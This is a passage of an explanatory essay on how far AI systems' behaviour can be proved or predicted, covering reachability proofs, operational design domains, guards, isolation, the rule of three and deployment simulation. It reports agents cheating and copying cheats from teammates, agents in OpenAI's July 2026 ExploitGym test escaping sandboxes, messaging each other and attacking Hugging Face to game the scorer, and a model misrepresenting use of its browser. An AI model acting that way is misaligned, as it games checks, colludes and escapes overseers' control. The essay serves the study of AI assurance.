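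A model's tendencies can also determine what surroundings it ends up in. During the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, agents passed ideas to one another on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have reinforced a tendency that tests of single agents could have revealed. It is still unclear how strong the spread between agents was.

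In one of Vaid's results, the behavior of single agents predicted that of a group fairly well. Of the single agents that received the sentence about acceptance, 44% cheated, compared with 33% in the teams' first round. This makes sense because other agents can influence a language model only through its input, which a tester can write and show to a single agent. Vaid did roughly this with the prepared files.

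But the tester has to know what to write. A tester who had run gpt-5.6-luna alone with the original instructions would have expected about 7% of agents to cheat, and had no particular reason to add a sentence about acceptance or a teammate's code. Model rankings may not carry over either. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model than the one that never cheated, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

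If a model never cheats whatever its teammates do, a claim that it won't cheat needs no assumption about them, and step 4 is false for that claim. Opus 5.5 may be such a model, but 84 honest reports can't establish it. A model that cheated in 3.5% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of never cheating in 84 independent trials.

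## Attempts to close the system by design

Step 4 holds that the claims people care about most depend on assumptions that are hard to check and liable to fail. The main objection is that engineers can change a network's surroundings and restrict the system until the remaining assumptions are few and easy to check. Railways, for example, fence the track to keep cows off it, which is easier than predicting where the cows will go.

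The table lists four ways of doing this. Each one removes an unknown but relies on a new assumption.

| Method | What engineers no longer need to know | What they have to assume instead |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the network together with a model of the machine it steers | Which inputs the network will receive as its own outputs take effect | The model fits the real machine |
| Limit use to stated conditions | How the network behaves in all other conditions | The system notices when it leaves those conditions and can then stop safely |
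| Put a verified component between the network and the world | What the network will output | The component has correct information about the world |
| Isolate the system | What the outside world contains | There is no way through the barrier |

### Proofs about a network and its machine

The ACAS Xu proofs cover the advice a network gives in a stated situation, not whether two aircraft will miss each other if the pilots follow it. Proving that they will miss also requires equations for how the aircraft move, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the network gives the next. Control engineers use the term *plant* for the machine that a controller steers, here the aircraft.

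Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach. It begins with a set of starting states, such as a range of positions and speeds. The tool bounds the network's outputs over that set, then uses the plant's equations to compute a new set containing every state the plant could be in when the network next acts. It repeats this for as many rounds as the claim covers. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the plant cannot reach one in that time.

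The computed sets can become far too large. Suppose a cart starts between 1 and 2 metres from a wall, and every second a controller moves it half of the remaining distance towards the wall. After three seconds, the cart is between 0.125 and 0.25 metres away, and it never hits the wall. With simple interval bounds, the cart moves between 0.5 and 1 metre in the first second, so its new distance is between 0 and 1.5 metres. After two more rounds, the bounds run from −1.5 to 1.875 metres, which includes positions beyond the wall. The error arises because the method treats the size of each move as independent of the cart's position, and it grows with each round. Tracking such dependencies or splitting the set of starting states tightens the bounds, as it does for a network on its own.

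The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares these tools without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools and 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four of those tools on the same benchmarks, with almost the same results but some faster times. At least one tool settled each benchmark except spacecraft docking, though in two cases only after simplifying the problem. The table gives some of the 2026 results.

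| Benchmark | What the network should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Climb to a set height and stay there | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Airplane | Keep its sideways position and its angles within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
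| Cart with a pole | Balance the pole | One tool proved it, for starting ranges 40% as wide as specified |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool settled it |

All these networks have at most about a thousand units, far fewer than some networks that verifiers can analyse on their own. The docking controller behaves well in simulations, but the set that one tool computed for it grew too large to be useful. Designers can make proofs easier by changing how they train a network. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a robot that steers around an obstacle, but 2 seconds to verify one trained on sets of inputs instead of single points.

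The results also depend on what the model assumes about people. In the benchmark VerticalCAS, networks related to ACAS Xu advise a pilot whose aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below. Most of the advisories leave the pilot a choice of accelerations. Some tools cannot handle every choice, so they model either a pilot who always takes the middle option or one who always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that the first pilot stays more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten seconds, but found that the second, with the same networks and aircraft, does not.

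Timing can matter just as much. In another benchmark, a network has half a second to bring a pendulum's angle into a certain range. Three tools proved that the network succeeds if it reads the angle 20 times a second and holds its output steady in between. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and it found a starting position from which the pendulum misses the range. Each result is correct for its own model, and an engineer has to find out which model fits the device.

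Engineers can usually check when a model of a machine holds. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car ahead brakes in one particular way, and its equations have no term for ice, but engineers can test real cars to find out when those equations hold. The "plant" of a coding agent, meaning the system it acts on, includes a company's files and the people who edit them, and nobody has comparable equations for an office.

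### Stated conditions of use

Makers of automated vehicles usually limit their claims to a stated *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which they designed the system to work, such as certain roads, areas, weather and times of day. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the domain sets boundaries in an otherwise open environment.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarizes the draft, which required manufacturers to describe the domain in which a vehicle would operate, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring their vehicles' performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for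 driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulators evidently do not expect a stated domain and tests before release to establish how a vehicle will perform in use.

A stated domain protects people only if the vehicle notices when it leaves it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out an argument that automated trucks driving between depots cause no unreasonable risk when this happens. It depends on three claims:

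- The truck classifies the current conditions correctly.
- It works out from these conditions that it has left its domain.
- It then carries out a manoeuvre that minimizes the risk, such as pulling over.

Whether given conditions lie inside a domain is a question of logic, so a program can prove the answer. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates descriptions of the domain and of the current conditions into formulas for a solver. If a truck's domain allows up to 5 millimetres of rain an hour and its sensor reports 8, the solver proves that the truck is outside its domain. But if 8 millimetres are falling and the sensor reports 3, the solver correctly proves that the reported conditions are inside the domain, and the truck keeps driving outside it.

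*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitoring to aircraft that land by camera, raises a more basic difficulty. Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions in which a system will work. The boundaries they can state, such as "clear daylight", may not match the limits of the network's training data. A scene with low sun reflecting off a wet runway may count as clear daylight but resemble none of the training images.

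Two recalls by the robotaxi company Waymo are examples of a domain that turned out to be too wide. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that entered construction zones on freeways. Six drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo says the cars did this because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zones, or both.

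In both cases, Waymo learned from its cars' mistakes where the boundary should have been, but it could then move the boundary quickly. It owned all 3,791 cars in the first recall, and on the day of the flood it barred them from driving where and when the risk of flooding on fast roads was high. It also restricted freeway driving while it investigated the construction zones. By contrast, a hydrologist who discovers that a model is wrong about some of the rock cannot stop water from entering that rock.

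### Simple guards for complicated networks

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and instead verify a simpler component between it and the outside world, such as a filter that stops an email assistant from writing to outsiders. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a general case for such guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, starting from the limits of testing.

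Airliners are supposed to have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Even 50% confidence that it will run for a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

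Aircraft makers rely on understanding their designs as well as testing them. If they are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours of successful testing support a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody understands the inner workings of trained networks well enough for such confidence. They would therefore trust the network as little as possible and rely on guards, some of which are simple enough for engineers to understand and check in the traditional way. If a guard reliably blocks every dangerous output, the safety claim needs only weak assumptions about the network.

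The argument is sound, but a guard also needs information. A guard that limits the speed of a robot arm needs only a speed sensor, but one that prevents a car from hitting pedestrians must locate them, and usually the only practical way to do that is with another trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem. They suggest arranging guards in layers, so that a guard that uses AI has simpler guards of its own, and building the layers differently so that they are less likely to fail together.

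How much a second layer helps depends on how independent its mistakes are from the main network's. Suppose a car's main network and its second layer each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one pedestrian in a million. But if both rely on cameras and low sun causes all their mistakes, they will miss the same pedestrians, and the second layer will prevent nothing. Engineers can only find out which case is closer to the truth by observation.

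Guards for language-model agents have a similar limitation when a rule requires judgement. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines commands that need special permission before Codex runs them. This guard can take into account much more than whether a command is on a forbidden list, but nobody has proved that it will catch every dangerous command.

Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that many disasters happen even though every component works as specified, because the components interact in ways nobody anticipated. They think this often results from drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly.

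### Isolation and the July 2026 break-in

A guard has to judge every output, whereas isolation is meant to keep bad outputs from affecting anything important. In July 2026, OpenAI was relying on isolation while it tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, required an agent to exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers cut off from other systems, and OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

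OpenAI meant to close the sandboxes by preventing agents from reaching the internet or communicating with agents working on other tasks. But it let them install software from a shared service that was connected to the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says that these controls balanced security and utility given the threats it knew about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox.

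*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through the shared service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do.

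METR's evidence is unusually detailed but has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. There were so many that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, which did not cover earlier incidents during training. OpenAI's own report describes the same main events, but it is not fully independent because it drew partly on METR's work.

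The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared service, which better verification might have found. Communicating through the service did not require a flaw. OpenAI found that, in May, agents in training had already begun leaving notes for one another there, using access that the company had given them for installing software. As far as METR understands, the service's developers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another. A proof that the service met its specification would therefore not have ruled out the notes, unless the specification required users' activity to be hidden from one another.

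The assumption also persisted after evidence against it appeared. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and some of the messages. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the company blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. However, the leaders responsible for the response did not realize how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

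An agent can search for a way out of isolation, unlike sand in a sealed drum. These agents had a reason to search, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Isolation is supposed to keep a system safe whatever the agents inside are like, but whether the barrier holds depends on how capable and persistent they are, so a barrier that held for last year's model may fail for a newer one.

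One can fairly object that the incident does not prove isolation cannot work, since OpenAI's isolation was incomplete and a computer with no connection to a shared service would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since banned all internet access for its riskiest tests, including access through other services, except for a restricted service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific tasks. It also surrounds these tests with two independent layers of network controls and is developing tools that use its own models to check regularly for gaps. It explains that establishing a guarantee once is not enough because the environment keeps changing, a reason Lehman would have recognized.

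According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since it is also changing how it trains and monitors its models. It reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do less well against a new kind of attack.

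### The price of closure

The shared service was there to let agents install software, which allows them to do more. Removing such connections makes a system easier to reason about but less useful, and OpenAI says its new measures have required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Even perfect isolation ends when someone uses the results. For example, a program that an agent writes in a sealed sandbox leaves it when a company installs the program.

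Guards also produce false alarms. Suppose an agent issues a million commands, 100 of which are harmful, and a guard blocks 99% of the harmful commands and 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful commands and misses one, but it also blocks about 20,000 harmless ones. A person who reviews every blocked command will find about 200 false alarms for each harmful command, and may start approving commands without reading them.

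These drawbacks matter little in some narrow deployments. A truck that drives between two depots uses a few roads that engineers can inspect, has few possible actions, and can usually stop safely. If its makers exclude snow, the worst result may be a late delivery. They still have to assume that the truck's sensors detect snow, but they can test this assumption on those roads before relying on it. For such a system, the objection to step 4 largely succeeds.

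A general-purpose assistant has none of these advantages. People want it because it can help with tasks its developers did not list, so fully specifying the conditions in which it may be used would remove much of its value. Stopping is not always safe either, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby give a larger role to resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, but they point out that this is not enough where a failure would be irreversible.

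A general-purpose model can be deployed for a narrow purpose. A bank could connect one to software that allows only two actions, showing customers their own balance and passing them to a member of staff. The claim that the assistant will never move a customer's money then depends on a small amount of ordinary software that engineers can verify. It requires no assumptions about the model and few about what customers type. The claim that customers will understand what the assistant tells them about their finances is as open as before. If the bank later adds transfers, even the claim about money will depend on whether the person typing owns the account.

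## What can be predicted without proof

A bank that cannot prove its assistant's answers will be right can still test them. According to step 5 of the argument, the closed-system exception does not cover the predictions that matter, but a prediction can be reliable without falling under that exception. Oreskes and colleagues used the word "confirmation" for support from observation, and statisticians can calculate how much confirmation a set of tests provides.

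### Tests that find no failures

Suppose testers run a system on 3,000 cases drawn at random from its future uses, and it fails in none of them. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n. Medical researchers use it for complications that have not yet occurred, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

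If people then use the system a billion times, a failure rate just below 0.1% would still mean nearly a million failures. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The calculation uses no information about the network and depends entirely on the assumption that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the later uses. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are really 30 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the system handles all the rewordings of a question alike. The testers then have only 30 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 10%. Testers also have to assume that later uses will resemble past ones, an assumption about the world that belongs in Jackson and Zave's W.

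Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when a result without failures is informative. Suppose 520 prompts produce no harmful replies. If the model's true rate of harmful replies is either 1% or 0.5%, this result cuts the odds in favour of 1% by a factor of about 14. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it cuts the odds in favour of 0.1% by less than a quarter.

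Improving the tests can help more than running more of them. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At the lower pair of rates, testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to reduce the odds as much.

Developers can often fix the failures they find, so they may care more about kinds they have not yet seen. A classic method estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once and dividing by the number of cases. If 240 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the estimate is 8%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit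 on this chance that remains valid even if developers check it after every session and stop as soon as they like the result. In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

Their guarantee also requires a fixed distribution of uses, or one that differs from the test distribution in a known way. It limits how often new failures occur but not how much damage they do. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

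### Held-out data from social systems

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the resulting score estimates the model's average error on further draws from the same distribution if the test examples are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. Any wider conclusion needs additional assumptions that, together with the score, entail it.

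Developers often want a wider conclusion. A film website has the ratings that its users chose to give, mostly of popular films, but its developers may want to know how well a model predicts every user's opinion of every film. Nickel (2024) proved in *No Free Delivery Service* that, under certain assumptions, developers cannot determine this from held-out ratings. Nickel calls such data *passively collected* because a social system produces it and the developers do not choose the sample.

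Nickel defines a *possible world* as a complete table of ratings that agrees with all the known ratings and with whatever the developers assume about tastes. Let L be the model's true average error in one such world, and let θ be the estimate of it from held-out data. Testing is valid if θ is within some small distance ε of L with high probability, where the probability is taken over the possible worlds. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

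- The table has rank at most k, which means that every user's row of ratings is a mixture of the same k basic patterns of taste.
- All possible worlds are equally likely.
- Every pair of a user and a film counts equally towards the true error.
- The numbers of ratings per user and per film follow power laws, so a few users and films have a great many ratings and most have few.

Working out how a user mixes k patterns requires at least k ratings from that user. With fewer, infinitely many mixtures fit the data, and their predictions for films the user has not rated can differ by any amount. The same is true of films with fewer than k ratings. The exact condition is slightly stricter, because the films a user has rated also need enough ratings from other users who meet the condition. If any user or film fails it, the probability that θ is within ε of L is zero for every possible estimate, including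 those that give extra weight to unpopular films to correct the imbalance.

Power laws make this a serious problem. Nickel shows that the expected number of users for whom testing can be valid is at most n × u(k) × k^−α, where n is the number of users, k is the rank of their tastes, α measures how quickly the power law falls, and u(k) changes slowly with k. With values that match a well-known set of book ratings, testing could be valid for all users at rank 8, 59% at rank 10, 11% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100.

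Nickel demonstrated the problem on MovieLens 100k, a set of film ratings long used to compare recommendation systems. He generated 100 complete tables of rank 50 that matched the known ratings almost exactly. For half of the missing ratings, the largest disagreement among the tables was more than 77% of the full range. The median disagreement between two tables was 23% to 49%, depending on the pair. Some groups of users were also much better covered than others. At rank 60, testing could be valid for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers.

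The theorem shows that this kind of test cannot establish how good the models are, not that the models are bad. It also does not apply to all held-out testing, which Nickel accepts can be valid for new data from the same source, and for the users and films with enough ratings. Testing can likewise be valid when a company samples last month's conversations to estimate a chatbot's error rate in similar ones. But if the company wants to know whether the chatbot is right about every fact, including those that hardly anyone writes about, it faces the problem Nickel describes.

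The assumption that all possible worlds are equally likely is also open to challenge. Nickel makes it to assume as little as possible about the world, but someone who knows about people's tastes may have good reason to think some tables far more likely than others. Real ratings also have a highest and a lowest value, so they can differ only so much, and the probability of exactly zero is an idealization.

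### Forecasting rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only whether each test failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. Because a model chooses tokens partly at random, a query that it refuses a thousand times may still have a small probability of getting a dangerous answer. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*, and they found that the highest such probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

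For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries in a test have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

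One test of the method used queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

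The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. The researchers checked it only on simulated deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, but that requires the same regularity to hold far beyond the range they observed.

A probability measured for one query may also be a poor estimate for a similar one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that harmless rewording of a question can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They also showed that checking only one reply per question can miss many harmful replies. When the model Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions.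 When it picked tokens with some randomness and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute. To use fewer samples, Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for how much more likely each reply has become. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples.

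### Forecasts compared with later behaviour

OpenAI has compared forecasts of this kind with how its models behaved after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and later in the new model's conversations with users. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

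Most of these comparisons were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release. They improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, exist for only some kinds of misbehaviour. For those kinds, the simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

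However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. This removed any error from changes in what users asked, but the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' messages evidently did not change enough between these releases to spoil the forecasts, which is a success for prediction without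 proof.

The same study gives direct evidence that a model's behaviour in use can change even when the model does not. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than they did from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation, but the instructions are part of the deployed system.

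For agents, the researchers also had to simulate the results of commands. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model produced these results with access to a copy of the original code and records of earlier commands. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had neither the code nor the records. OpenAI later used a deployment simulation to forecast GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in its internal coding work.

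Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. Old conversations also may not show what a model will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.

Ordinary benchmarks seem to be a weaker guide. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and found that high-scoring systems were often not reliably useful. These were documented cases, not a random sample, so they do not show how common such failures are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies. Tests can also overstate problems, since Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI's models behaved better in use than in safety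 tests.

### A network compared with an aquifer

Some of these methods have no counterpart in hydrology, where nobody can replace an aquifer with a new one and watch how it responds to last month's rain. In other ways, an aquifer is easier to predict than a deployed network. The table separates differences that affect how open a claim is from those that affect how easily people can confirm it.

| | Deployed network | Aquifer | Mainly affects |
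|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Developers can make as many as they like | There is only one | Confirmation |
| Reruns | Developers can reset it and change one line of its input | Nobody can restore last year's water and try again | Confirmation |
| Inspection | Developers can read every weight and every intermediate result | Hydrologists have scattered samples | Openness |
| Reaction to tests | It may recognize a test and behave differently | It does not | Confirmation |
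| Lifetime | Companies often replace it within months | It changes slowly | Confirmation |
| Known laws | Nobody has laws for what its users will do | Water obeys known physical laws | Openness |

Researchers can copy and rerun a network to look for the causes of failures as well as count them, as the AI Security Institute did when it replayed the July 2026 incident. But they can copy only the network and the surroundings they have recorded. They cannot reset its users, and the errors in OpenAI's forecasts show that even the company's own service is hard to copy exactly.

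Complete inspection reduces openness only for claims about the function f. It also helps with confirmation, because Angell and colleagues' shortcut requires access to the model's internal activity.

Testers of networks have to assume that the model did not change its behaviour for the test before they can treat a good result as confirmation. Hydrologists do not need this assumption when they test an aquifer. Their test can disturb the aquifer, for instance when they pump water out to see how the level responds, but the water does not flow differently because someone is measuring it.

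Deployed models are replaced often, and part of the evidence no longer applies after each release, because evidence about one model supports predictions about its successor only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. But each release also lets forecasters check their accuracy again. Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with results from three releases, and for GPT-5.4 they needed only two weeks of use. The review that Oreskes and colleagues cited had only five old groundwater forecasts to check.

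Physical laws support predictions about conditions that nobody has observed. The same law relates pressure to flow in sampled and unsampled rock, although a hydrologist still has to estimate how easily water passes through each. Nobody has a comparable law for what customers will ask a chatbot next year. *The state of macro-energy systems research* describes a similar problem in models of national energy systems, which include economic and political decisions. Modellers can test a climate model by starting it from past conditions and comparing the result with what happened. To do the same for an energy model, they would need to know what information every decision-maker had at the time, which is impossible. A network's developers can record every input it received, but they cannot record all the information its users received.

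A deployed network is much easier to experiment on than an aquifer, but claims about its use are not clearly less open. Developers have complete information about the network itself, but they have no laws describing some of the other parts of the system in which it is used.

### How much openness rules out

On one reading of the validation critique, openness rules out only certainty, which fits the 1994 article's account of confirmation. Scientists who follow Oreskes often work this way. *Modelling Exposure by Spraying Activities* explains that nobody can run experiments for every situation in which people might use models of exposure to sprays. It therefore calls testing these models "evaluation", citing a 1998 paper by Oreskes, and describes using cautious assumptions where information is uncertain. On this reading, step 5 is true but is little cause for worry, since people rely on uncertain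 predictions all the time.

A stronger reading is that openness also rules out justified confidence about conditions nobody has observed. For example, Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's internet searches, was accurate for several years and then suddenly misjudged both the timing and the severity of outbreaks (Keevers 2019, *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*). Tests on held-out data had not revealed the problem in advance, because such tests cannot detect that a system will change. Li and colleagues make the mathematical point that if the chance of a failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, past results would provide no information about the next result.

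The stronger reading, taken literally, rules out too much. Every conversation with a chatbot is new in some respect, yet OpenAI's forecasts for new conversations were often good. Engineers can also be confident about conditions nobody has observed if they have independent grounds. They could calculate a spacecraft's path to Mars before anything had flown there because they had good reason to think gravity works the same way along the route. Proofs can also provide such grounds, as with the email assistant's address filter, which should work even on messages unlike any sent before.

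The two readings therefore disagree mainly about cases where people have neither observations of similar conditions nor a law or proof that covers new ones. In those cases the stronger reading seems right. Developers don't need certainty to forecast how often next month's chatbot will invent facts, if they have measured the rate for earlier models and people will use the new one in much the same way. GPT-5.2 invented facts in about 268 of every 100,000 replies. If the developers then let the same model spend customers' money, they can infer very little from that rate about how often it will make unwanted purchases, so they will have to begin with small sums and watch what happens.
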